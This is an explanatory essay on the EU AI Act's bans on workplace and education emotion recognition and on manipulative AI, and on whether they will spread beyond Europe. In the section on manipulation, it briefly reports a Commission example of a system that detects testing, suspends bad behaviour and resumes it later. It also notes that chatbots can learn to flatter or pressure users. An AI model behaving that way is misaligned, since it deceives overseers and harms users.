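# Will European rules on emotion recognition and manipulative AI spread beyond Europe?

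## What the European bans cover and what it would mean for them to spread

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk. Most systems carry no new duties, some carry disclosure duties, "high-risk" systems must meet detailed requirements, and Article 5 forbids a short list of practices. One entry on that list, Article 5(1)(f), the emotion ban, forbids AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Two other entries, Article 5(1)(a) and (b), the manipulation bans, forbid AI that distorts people's behaviour through manipulation, deception or the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and that causes significant harm or is likely to. All three bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

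EU rules sometimes shape products or laws elsewhere without any treaty requiring it, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". If that happened with these bans, employees and chatbot users in countries with no such law would get much the same protection as Europeans. Otherwise, vendors could go on selling products outside the EU that are banned within it.

It isn't obvious whether the bans will spread, partly because they work differently. The emotion ban depends on the setting in which someone uses a system. The same voice-analysis software can be unlawful when a call centre uses it on its agents and lawful when the centre uses it on callers. A vendor may therefore be able to comply by controlling who uses the software and for what, without changing it, so the ban looks easy to confine to Europe. The manipulation bans depend on what a system does to people. A company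 that trains its chatbot not to push users towards self-harm has little reason to build a worse version for other continents, but it also has reasons for that training unrelated to EU law. If systems behaved well worldwide, it would be hard to show that the manipulation bans were the reason.

### The emotion ban

The wording in force is a single sentence that covers three acts: placing a system on the market, putting it into service "for this specific purpose", and using it (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). Almost every other term needed explaining, which the European Commission did two days after the ban took effect, in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) (the Guidelines). The Guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European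 Union can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators still rely on them. The German regulator's overview, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, is based almost entirely on them.

The ban covers systems that identify an emotion by matching a face or voice to a pre-programmed pattern, and systems that infer it by analysis, typically using a model trained on data. The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. It treats happiness, anger, shame and amusement only as examples, and a vendor cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". Detecting an expression that anyone could see is not covered, so a broadcaster may use software that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. But if the software infers from the smile that the newsreader is happy, it is recognising an emotion.

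The scope of the ban on emotion recognition is unclear in places. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, discusses the difficulties. Nobody has said whether "mood" counts as an emotion, or what happens when emotion inference is a side feature of a tool for something else, such as transcribing meetings. The Act also defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that detects "emotions or intentions", whereas the ban mentions only emotions. The ban therefore might not cover a tool that guessed from video calls which employees were about to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both treat intentions as covered, but the Forum thinks the Act's wording suggests otherwise.

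The Commission has given two explanations of why the Act allows software that monitors a pilot's tiredness. Its Guidelines, following the Act's preamble, treat pain and fatigue as physical states, so software that warns pilots or drivers of their own fatigue does not recognise emotions at all. The Commission's question-and-answer page about the Act instead gives monitoring a pilot's tiredness as an example of the safety exception. The difference would matter to an employer who wanted to measure fatigue among office staff for reasons unrelated to safety, because the ban would cover this only under the second explanation. The text of the Act better supports the first.

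#### The biometric limit

The most consequential limit on the ban in Article 5(1)(f) is that, according to the Commission's Guidelines, it covers only AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data. In the AI Act, this means personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as face or voice. The article itself refers only to AI systems that infer emotions and does not mention the data they use. The limit comes from the definition of an "emotion recognition system" in Article 3(39), a term the ban does not use. The Commission applies the limit to the ban so that it matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

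This article therefore does not cover analysis of written text. Oddly, it bans software that infers an employee's irritation from the rhythm of their keystrokes but not software that infers it from the words they type.

The Commission's reading is defensible but not secure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44*, the passage of the preamble that gives the reasons for the ban, supports it by describing the danger as coming from systems that use biometric data, and the Bundesnetzagentur has adopted the same limit. The argument against it is that a legislature that defines a term and then avoids using it probably does so for a reason. The scope of the limit is also disputed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm the identification of a unique person. The Commission applies the AI Act's wider definition,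 which has no such condition, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act's preamble calls for an interpretation in the light of the GDPR's concept. If the Court of Justice interpreted it that way, the ban would not cover systems that infer emotion from a face but cannot identify the person.

Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, describes the general weakness of rules that depend on the kind of input. In the paper's example, an employer receives a score that classifies an applicant as emotionally unstable. The applicant faces the same judgement whether the score comes from neural signals recorded by a wearable device or from their writing and old online posts, but the law may protect against only one of the two. Horiuchi grants that a boundary based on source is clearer to administer, and that some sources are more invasive than others. The same reasoning also applies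 to voices. A vendor can avoid the emotion ban by analysing transcripts of calls instead of recordings, and any country that copied the ban along with the Commission's interpretation would cover faces, voices and bodies but still allow emotional surveillance through text.

#### Work, education and the exceptions

"Workplace" covers offices, shops, cars and video calls, and the ban protects contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. The European Commission also includes recruitment and probation, because the imbalance of power begins before anyone signs a contract. "Education institutions" covers public and private institutions at every level, online or in person, including their admissions.

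A call centre shows where the boundary runs:

- It may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger.
- It may use the same technique on its customers, for instance to help staff cope with angry callers. The system then counts as high-risk.
- It may use emotion recognition to train its own staff, provided that the results never reach human resources and have no effect on the working relationship.

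The same pattern holds in education. An adult may choose to use a language-learning app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but not to detect anxiety.

Only one of the two reasons for the ban explains why it is limited to work and education. The first, given in Recital 44, is doubt that the systems are reliable or generalise well, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does so from one occasion to the next. That doubt applies as much to customers as to employees. The second reason, which does explain the limit, is that employees and students are in a weak position to refuse. Other governments may be persuaded by one reason and not the other.

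The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. A therapeutic system must be a certified medical device, and the European Commission has in mind uses such as helping an employee or student with autism. General stress monitoring does not qualify, nor does detecting burnout or depression among staff. "Safety" means life and health, so an employer cannot invoke it to prevent theft. An employer may measure anxiety where it poses a specific danger, as with someone who operates dangerous machines or handles dangerous chemicals, but may not reuse the data to assess performance. These limits remove much of the market for software that employers buy in the name of "well-being".

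### The manipulation bans

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only when three conditions are all met. The AI system must deploy a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

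**The technique.** Subliminal techniques work below awareness, such as by flashing images too quickly to notice. The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques. The European Commission takes "purposefully manipulative" to mean designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, often by exploiting cognitive biases. For example, a system might tailor messages to someone's personal data and weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot uses a synthetic voice to scam someone by posing as a relative.

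Under the Commission's reading, a system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no person intended it to be. It may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, happens to reward manipulation. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. Nor does it usually cover a chatbot's ordinary factual errors, if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system away from sensitive settings such as health or elections. One of the Commission's examples of deception initially has no human victim. In it, a system recognises when someone is testing it, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. That may also be unlawful if significant harm is reasonably likely.

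The Guidelines draw on EU consumer law to interpret the distortion requirement. An authority need not prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that the technique is capable of changing it. The authority usually considers the average member of the group that the system affects. When the manipulation is highly personalised, the average member is no longer a sensible test, and it may look at specific individuals.

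The requirement of significant harm limits the ban on manipulative AI more than its other elements do. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is "significant" depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the victims are. A chatbot that encourages suicide clearly qualifies. So does a well-being chatbot that drives users to exercise without rest or water until one of them has a heart attack, even if its provider meant only to promote health. Another of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with addiction-like behaviour and a risk of suicide. But the Commission also describes a lawful companion app, which uses human-like design and emotional computing to keep people engaged but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The two apps differ more in their effects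 on users than in their design, so a company cannot tell from its app's features alone which kind it has built.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or specific social or economic situation makes them easier to exploit. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but no one has to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because these groups are already less able to make one or to protect themselves. The European Commission's examples are an AI toy that rewards children with virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. The article covers only these three categories, and loneliness, which a companion app might well exploit, is not a "specific social or economic situation". A case about lonely adults would therefore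 have to go through Article 5(1)(a) and show that the system impaired an informed decision.

#### Lawful persuasion

Not all influence is banned. The European Commission separates persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the influence is open, whether the person can still weigh up the information, and whose interests it serves. A company persuades if it analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better, but it manipulates if it does so secretly to offer a more expensive product when they are most likely to give in. With consent, even a subliminal technique can be legal, so a language course may use one if the learner knows about it and freely agrees. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and personalised advertising that complies with privacy and consumer law usually falls outside the ban.

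Some manipulative practices are lawful because they are unlikely to cause significant harm. Companies may send their staff fake phishing emails for training. A music service may infer a listener's mood and choose songs to match, as long as it avoids repeatedly playing depressing music to depressed people. The ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education, so it doesn't apply to the music service. But if a firm uses emotion recognition in other settings to manipulate people and significant harm is likely, the manipulation bans can still apply.

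### Who must comply, with what, and when

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The bans bind both, though not equally. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot is supposed to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release. The provider of a general-purpose system that can detect emotions may have no way of knowing whether a customer will use it on employees, shoppers or patients. The European Commission suggests that such a provider exclude the unlawful use in its terms, give clear instructions, and act if it learns of misuse. An employer who ignores those terms is still liable. The manipulation ban therefore affects how a provider designs its product, while a provider can often address the emotion recognition ban in its contracts. This difference affects which ban a global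 company would find it natural to apply everywhere.

A breach of Article 5 carries the Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, on their own initiative or after a complaint. The European Commission gives the size of the fines as a reason to read the prohibitions narrowly.

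The Act can apply to companies outside the EU. Article 2, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, covers providers anywhere that place systems on the EU market, deployers established or located in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output "is used in the Union". Offering online access to a system counts as supplying it to the market. On this wording, a Canadian firm that scores job interviews in Toronto and sends the scores to a client in Munich falls under the Act even if it has no office in Europe. The text is less clear about a French company that runs emotion recognition in its own office in Brazil. The company is a deployer established in the EU, but Article 1 refers to the use of AI systems "in the Union".

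The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, and people who use AI privately. Open-source systems are not exempt from the bans in Article 5. Member states may give workers more protection than the Act does, for example by forbidding emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties after technical standards and national oversight bodies ran late. It did not change the wording of the emotion ban or the manipulation bans, but it added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI that generates intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to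 the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

Since 2 August 2026, deployers of emotion recognition systems that remain legal have had to tell people that the system is analysing them. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* explains that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The high-risk requirements for these systems start only on 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. A European call centre that analyses its callers' voices for emotion must therefore tell them already, but it has another year before the high-risk requirements apply.

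### Three things called the Brussels effect

Commentators use "the Brussels effect" for several processes at once, and a good deal of disagreement about whether EU rules spread comes from this. The independent scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four:

1. The EU law itself applies to companies abroad.
2. Other legislatures emulate the EU law.
3. Companies adopt the EU rule worldwide of their own accord.
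4. The EU gets its standards into international agreements and technical standards, which countries then implement.

Only the third is Bradford's main sense of the term, which Greenleaf quotes as "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets". Market forces spread the rules in that case, without any country outside Europe passing a law. Greenleaf counts the other three as legal (de jure) effects.

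Three categories are enough to assess whether the bans will spread: extraterritorial reach, de jure spread and de facto spread, the first three items on Greenleaf's list. International agreements are best seen as a route to de jure or de facto spread. A treaty leads to de jure spread when a country writes it into law. A technical standard can also be written into law, or companies can adopt it voluntarily, which would be de facto spread. The table gives an observation that would count as an example of each category.

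| | Emotion ban | Manipulation bans |
|---|---|---|
| **Extraterritorial reach**: the EU rule applies to a foreign firm because it serves the EU or its output is used there | An American vendor switches off emotion scores for employers in the EU | An EU authority fines an Asian company over a companion app that harmed users in Spain |
| **De facto spread**: firms apply the rule outside Europe although no law there requires it | The vendor removes the scores for employers everywhere and cites the AI Act | A chatbot company changes a design worldwide to meet the Act, where local law allowed the old one |
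| **De jure spread**: another government writes the rule, or one modelled on it, into its law | A statute bans emotion inference at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | A statute bans subliminal or manipulative AI that causes significant harm |

Extraterritorial reach should not count as spread, because it protects people in Europe, and a foreign company that obeys is only complying with a law that binds it. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the headline is that an American company has changed its product to satisfy EU rules. The way to tell them apart is to look at what the company still offers customers elsewhere. If it sells one version in the EU and another outside, that differentiation is direct evidence against de facto spread.

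A vendor might drop emotion recognition worldwide for reasons other than the Act, such as customers' distrust of the science, poor sales, or a law in its home country. The timing of the change and the company's own explanations help to identify the cause, as does any match with the Act's unusual boundaries. For example, a firm that in every country withdrew emotion scores for employees but kept them for customers would be following a distinction that the Act makes and that few companies would have made on their own. A clause in worldwide terms of use that forbids emotion recognition at work is some evidence of spread, but weaker evidence than the removal of the feature, since an employer in a country without the ban might ignore the clause at little risk.

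Claims that the manipulation bans have spread need stronger evidence. Almost any large AI company would try to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide even without the Act, and consumer and liability law in many countries gives it further reason to. Worldwide safeguards are therefore weak evidence on their own. Better evidence would be a change that a company made because of the Act and that lost it money, such as a companion app giving up a profitable way of keeping its users engaged.

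De jure spread is easier to check because it leaves a written record, but resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying, since two legislatures may object to the same practice independently. The evidence is much stronger when a foreign law repeats the Act's unusual combination of elements, or its drafters say they used the Act, than when a law contains only a general prohibition of manipulative technology. Partial copies will be common. For example, a law that lists emotion recognition at work as high-risk but leaves it legal adopts the EU's categories without the ban.

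A country can also reach a similar result through older European law. In 2022, before the emotion ban existed, the Hungarian data protection authority applied the GDPR to order Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts. A regulator outside Europe could already make the same decision under a privacy law modelled on the GDPR, which would be a Brussels effect of the GDPR and not of the AI Act.

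## The view that global firms will apply the bans everywhere

The best-known argument that the bans will become worldwide rules is based on companies' financial incentives. A company that sells in Europe must build a product that complies with European law. If selling that product everywhere costs less than maintaining another for the rest of the world, the company will do so, even if it disagrees with the rule and no other government acts.

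*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) set out this view as a general theory, and *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) gave a shorter version. The theory builds on the older idea of a "California effect". Companies that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict standards, and they often found it cheaper to meet them in every other US state too. Bradford's main addition was to specify the conditions under which this happens. Several economies are large enough to set rules for the world but don't, and even the EU does so with only some of its rules.

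*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a June 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, applies the argument to the AI Act. It suggests that global companies may find separate AI governance systems for each market too complex, legally risky and inefficient, and that the Act is strict enough to be the safe benchmark. The article cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. This is weak evidence that companies will apply the Act outside Europe, since an American company with European customers has to take it seriously for its European business alone.

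### Bradford's five conditions

In Bradford's theory, a rule spreads through companies only if five conditions hold: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products or conduct that companies cannot easily vary from market to market.

The market must be large enough that companies would rather adjust than leave. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, which applies the theory to AI in detail, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market for AI, and perhaps a little over 20%. But a company's choice depends on Europe's share of its own sales. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which had a strong presence in Europe, but hardly affected American ones, which sold almost no cars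 there. The big chatbot and social media companies, like the Japanese manufacturers, have a strong presence in Europe. Vendors of workplace emotion recognition vary more. One that sells to multinational employers needs the European market, while one that sells only to call centres in Texas can ignore it.

Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. On paper, the Act's fines provide that power. Almada (2025) points out in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that the EU has hired legal and technical experts for its AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. The ban on emotion recognition should be easier to police than the bans on manipulation, because vendors advertise emotion scores and an inspector can check whether an employer has switched them on. To enforce the manipulation bans, an authority has to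 establish what a system does to people and how likely it is to harm them.

The EU's rule must also be stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect, or there is nothing to spread. The emotion ban meets this condition in any country where employers may legally analyse their employees' voices for anger. The manipulation bans add less, because they overlap with other countries' consumer and liability law. They add most in cases that law may barely cover, such as a companion app that makes its users dependent on it.

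Bradford calls the people or businesses that a rule targets "inelastic" if they will not move away to escape it. Capital is elastic, because traders could move their business to other financial centres if the EU taxed financial transactions heavily. Consumers are inelastic, because hardly anyone emigrates to get a different product. Chatbot users, employees and students are similarly inelastic. Employers are somewhat more mobile, and one could in principle move a call centre from Spain to Colombia and monitor its agents' emotions there. But Siegmann and Anderljung think that relocation is worthwhile only to escape very large compliance costs, and few employers would value emotion scores that highly.

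These four conditions explain why a company would obey the EU's rule in Europe. Whether it also follows the rule elsewhere depends on the fifth, non-divisibility, which Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, says "does the most analytical work in the theory". A company's conduct may be indivisible for three kinds of reason:

- **Legal.** In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the US authorities had cleared it. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the stricter regulator decided the matter for the whole world.
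- **Technical.** A company may be unable to separate the European part of its service from the rest, as Google once found with its data storage.
- **Economic.** American farmers could grow genetically modified crops for the home market and other crops for Europe. But they would have to keep the two apart in fields, machinery, storage and shipping, so some grow only varieties that the EU has approved.

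Bradford's own work gives a clear reason to doubt that firms will apply the emotion ban everywhere. *Exporting Standards* gives labour markets as an example of something divisible. A company can easily follow different rules on working hours, holidays and pensions in each country where it employs people. The emotion ban is another such rule for employers, since a company can stop scoring its agents' voices in Lyon and continue doing so in Manila.

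The best reply is that the ban also regulates the vendor's product. An employer can treat two offices differently at little cost, but a vendor has to build, test, document and support every version of its software. If a second version is expensive, the vendor may remove the feature altogether, and the employer in Manila will lose it too. Bradford's remark about labour markets therefore doesn't settle whether firms will apply the bans everywhere, because that depends on what a second version costs the vendor.

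This view is more plausible for the manipulation bans, because a chatbot's tendency to flatter or pressure its users comes largely from its training. A firm would find it much harder to sell a manipulative version in one country and a safe one in another than to vary a workplace policy, such as holiday allowance, between countries.

### When one version is cheaper than two

Siegmann and Anderljung refined the fifth condition, non-divisibility, by asking whether it is profitable for a company to divide its product, rather than whether it is possible. This makes the condition a matter of degree.

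In their account, a company faces two decisions when the EU introduces a strict rule. It must first decide whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it must decide what to sell elsewhere, and it compares the profits from two options:

- **The EU version abroad** brings in whatever foreign customers will pay for it, minus the running costs of complying with the EU rule for those customers too.
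- **A separate version abroad** brings in whatever foreign customers will pay for that, minus the costs of complying with local rules and of maintaining two products instead of one.

The cost of developing the EU version doesn't affect the comparison, because the company has already paid it in order to stay in Europe.

With a ban the comparison becomes simpler, since complying often means just leaving something out, which costs little to run. A company will then offer the EU version abroad when

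**D + R > L**

where *D* is the yearly cost of keeping a second version, *R* is the yearly reputational and legal cost of selling abroad what Europe bans, and *L* is the yearly profit that the company would lose abroad by dropping the feature.

A hypothetical company sells call-centre software that scores the emotions of both callers and employees, and it makes a profit of €40 million a year outside the EU. The emotion ban forces it to remove the employee scores in Europe. If it removed them everywhere, some foreign customers would leave or pay less, and it would lose 5% of its foreign profit, so *L* is €2 million. Maintaining a second version that keeps the scores would cost €3 million a year. Even if nobody abroad objects to the scores, so that *R* is zero, the company saves €1 million a year by removing them everywhere. Self-interest alone would therefore lead it to remove the scores for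 employees in Manila, where the European law doesn't apply.

The result depends on these numbers and on the company's size. If the second version cost €3 million, the company would keep the scores abroad if they were worth more than 7.5% of its foreign profit. A company with the same software and a foreign profit of €100 million would lose €5 million by dropping the scores, while a second version might still cost it about €3 million, so it would keep both versions. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise argue that the larger a company's market outside the EU, the more easily it can afford the fixed costs of a separate product. This weakens the popular view that the largest companies are the most likely to apply European rules abroad.

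A second version of a product costs money to engineer, and the company also has to work out which customers should get which version. Siegmann and Anderljung expect this sorting to be cheap in general, since a company can check a user's internet address or ask where they are. It may be harder in some cases under the emotion ban. If software analyses a video meeting between an employee in Lyon and another in Toronto, it must leave out the one in Lyon, and a mistake could lead to a fine. A company that already sells different versions in different regions can add another more cheaply.

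Selling a banned feature abroad can harm a company's reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of Nestlé, which was criticised for following lower standards in some developing countries than in Europe. They think AI companies are especially exposed to such complaints, because journalists are keen to criticise them and their own employees have a record of protest. Bradford argues that some companies could sell different versions of their products in different markets but prefer not to, because they want a single global brand and cannot risk suggesting that they care less about other customers than about Europeans.

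Contracts can add to this cost. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in four African countries, distinguishes direct legal exposure to the Act from exposure through customers' contracts, the evidence of good AI governance that European buyers expect, and scrutiny by supervisors or the public. For example, a call-centre company in Nairobi might answer calls for a Dutch insurer. If only the company's own managers in Nairobi see its agents' emotion scores, the Act probably doesn't apply to it. But the insurer may still forbid such scoring in its contract, to avoid embarrassment or legal doubt, and the company then has to weigh the value of the scores against the risk of losing the client. In the earlier example, if a second version cost only €1.5 million, the software company would keep the scores abroad as long as nobody objected. The risk of losing one client worth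 more than €500,000 a year would be enough to make it drop them.

A company's loss from dropping the feature depends on how much customers value it and whether they can get it from someone else. If every vendor dropped emotion scores, none would lose customers to a rival. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expect uniform products more often in markets with a few large companies, which can more easily settle on the same approach. Uniform products are less likely in a market with many small vendors, because each has reason to keep a feature the others have dropped.

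Applying EU rules abroad can also create political problems for companies, and this has changed Bradford's own assessment. In an interview for Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026), Bradford says that Europe's regulatory leadership has passed its peak. Companies used to apply the toughest standard everywhere for simplicity, but now that standard "might earn them punishment elsewhere". Bradford's main example is content moderation, where removing a post may satisfy European law and provoke a backlash in the United States. It is less clear that anyone would punish a company for declining to read employees' emotions or manipulate its users, so the point weakens the general theory more than it weakens the case for these bans.

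### Two ways a ban can spread through companies

Bans are unlikely to spread this way. A company that makes a safer product to meet an EU requirement can also sell that product elsewhere, but a company whose product is banned can withdraw it from Europe and go on selling it in other markets. A start-up whose only product is emotion scoring for employers, for example, has no European version to offer the rest of the world. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung expect that most of the Act's bans will not spread through companies, but they describe two ways a ban could.

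They were writing about the Commission's 2021 draft, which contained no ban on emotion recognition, only a duty to tell people when a system was detecting their emotions. The draft's ban on manipulation covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of age or disability, but not the "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that the final Act added. Their analysis therefore still applies to the manipulation ban, though the final version is wider than the one they studied, and it applies to the emotion ban only by extension.

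#### Redesigning the product

A company can sometimes change a product so that it no longer does what the law forbids. If it does this to stay in Europe, it has a compliant version that it can sell anywhere, and the rule *D + R > L* applies as usual.

The cost of a second version depends largely on how early in development the two versions split, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late "forking". A developer decides what to build, gathers data, trains a model, adjusts it for particular uses and finally adds an interface. An earlier split costs more because the company has to repeat every later step for each version. Changes near the end are cheap to confine to one region. Tesla, for example, used a software update to restrict its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe after the rules there changed, and left its cars elsewhere as they were.

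Removing manipulation only in Europe would probably require an early fork, with separate versions from an early stage of development. Manipulation tends to come from how a system is trained, so an engineer can't switch it off like a separate feature. A recommender system, which chooses what a social media user sees next, learns from data on what keeps people watching. If it learns to exploit compulsive users, the company would have to change the goal it is trained to pursue. If a chatbot has learned from people's ratings to flatter and pressure its users, the company would have to change the ratings or how it uses them, then retrain and test the model. Keeping the old behaviour outside Europe would mean doing much of this work twice for each new model. Siegmann and Anderljung note that companies are more likely to settle on one version if they replace their products often, as chatbot companies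 do.

The vagueness of the ban on manipulative AI may help it spread. Facebook and Google both complained to the Commission that the draft left it unclear which systems counted as manipulative. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that if such wording survived, companies would work hard to avoid the ban and would probably make changes early in development. A company that is unsure what is banned has more reason to change the underlying design than one that knows the smallest adjustment it can make for Europe.

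One of this argument's two weak points is technical. Developers can substantially change a finished model's behaviour by training it further on a little extra data or by filtering its answers. If that were enough to comply, a company could split its product into two versions late in development and maintain the second cheaply. Siegmann and Anderljung treat this as an open empirical question.

The commercial objection seems more serious. The manipulation bans are likely to spread most easily to the products where they are least needed. If the manipulation is an accident from which the company gains little, then *L*, the foreign profit it would lose by redesigning the product everywhere, is close to zero, and almost any cost of a second version makes a single redesign the better choice. But if a companion app earns most of its money from users who cannot stop using it, *L* may be most of its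 foreign profit, and its developer would have a strong reason to pay for two versions.

#### Changing what customers abroad expect

A European ban can also affect companies by changing opinion elsewhere. If people in other countries come to see a practice as one Europe found unacceptable, a company that still sells it there risks its reputation. The ban then raises *R* in the rule.

Siegmann and Anderljung illustrate this with facial recognition. In 2020 Microsoft, Amazon and IBM announced that they would not offer it to US police departments, although Microsoft left open the possibility of doing so under a suitable federal law. This shows that large companies will give up a lawful market when a technology becomes controversial enough, but not that European law can cause the controversy. The companies made their announcements during mass protests against American policing, before the Commission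 had proposed the AI Act.

Vendors will probably do better to comply with the emotion recognition ban only in Europe, since they may be able to turn off employees' emotion scores there without redesigning anything. Siegmann and Anderljung don't discuss such products directly, but they do discuss software for hiring and managing workers, which the draft AI Act classed as high-risk. They were unsure whether the rules for this software would spread. It attracts bad publicity, which pushes companies towards the strictest standard, but complying might make it work less well, and employers in different regions may want different things from it.

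One difficulty is that the emotion ban protects people who are not the vendor's customers. A chatbot user who feels manipulated can stop paying, but an employee who dislikes having their voice scored can only complain to an employer who chose the software and may be happy with it. For *R* to become large, employers would have to come to see emotion scores as a liability, whether because of unions, the press, their own European offices or doubts about the science.

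## The view that the bans will stop at Europe's borders

Sceptics can accept the arguments about costs and reputation and still conclude that most bans will change nothing outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung also assume this by default, since a company can obey a ban by leaving the European market. For example, a vendor of emotion scores could comply fully by ending its sales in Europe, which would give an employee in Ohio no new protection.

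This default fits a company whose whole product is illegal. When the ban covers only one feature, the sceptics' case depends on how cheaply the company can maintain two versions of the product.

### Connected platforms and local software

*The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler's analysis for the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that whether the rules affect a system outside Europe depends on how far it relies on an international network. LinkedIn's algorithms for placing job advertisements and suggesting candidates learn from interactions across its whole network, so the company would struggle to separate a European model from the rest. A developer of hiring software, by contrast, builds many models for different vacancies and languages, and can follow the EU's rules only for the European ones. Engler adds that code is much easier to vary than a production line,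 which is expensive for a manufacturer to change.

Engler was writing about the high-risk rules and said only briefly that the bans would "mostly be restricted to the EU". But his reasoning about those rules also applies to the emotion ban, and most of the products it affects are fairly local.

Some hiring software rates a candidate's enthusiasm or stress from their face and voice. It assesses one interview at a time, so a vendor can turn the ratings off for vacancies in Madrid without affecting those in Chicago. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the traits of a successful employee may differ between regions, which encourages companies to train or adjust their models separately. The EU's own objection that people express emotions differently across cultures gives vendors another reason to do so. A vendor may therefore already have regional models, in which case it has paid much of the cost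 of offering a different product in Europe.

Classroom software is also easy to divide by region. Engler cites educational technology as an example of software that generally runs independently in each locality, even when it connects a network of students. An exception might be an online university that teaches students in Germany and Brazil in the same seminar. Software that scored their boredom would have to exclude the students in Germany, and the university might prefer to switch it off for everyone.

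Engler was least sure about software for managing employees, which multinational companies often share across their offices. A vendor might comply with the Act everywhere so that its clients could use the product freely, or it might charge more for European use.

*EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, shows why it can be awkward to treat European staff separately. In its hypothetical case, the American sales chief of a global company wants one tool to analyse sales calls by staff in every country, and the company ranks the whole sales team on a monthly leaderboard. The tool mainly measures the customer's mood, but it can also detect the salesperson's enthusiasm.

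The company could try to rely on the European Commission's allowance for staff training. But the blog notes that this allowance is not in the Act itself, and that the company might struggle to prove the scores never affected anyone's pay or promotion. If it used the scores for everyone except its European staff, it could no longer compare the whole team in the same way. Its managers might decide that a tool without emotion scores was simpler.

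This is a problem for the sceptics, but a limited one, because the company could compare its salespeople worldwide on measures the ban doesn't cover, such as revenue or how much of each call they spend listening. It could still use emotion scores to coach its American staff.

Engler's distinction suggests that the manipulation bans are more likely to affect social media recommender systems outside Europe than companion chatbots. A recommender system resembles LinkedIn because it learns from users in many countries. A companion chatbot is closer to the hiring software because each user talks to it alone, and Engler notes that companies already provide many smartphone apps separately for different countries. If a chatbot company offers only one version worldwide, the more likely reason is the cost of training and testing a second model.

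### A switch for employees in Europe

The emotion ban depends on the setting, so a vendor can comply by changing only what its software does for employees in Europe. *EU AI Act Shock*, from the trade publication UC Today, reports that a typical call centre uses a single voice-analysis engine for both sides of a call. To keep selling lawful customer analysis in Europe, a vendor therefore has to build a way to turn off the employee's scores while leaving the customer's on. It can then keep scoring employees outside Europe at almost no extra cost. The exemption for customers makes the ban easier to confine to Europe.

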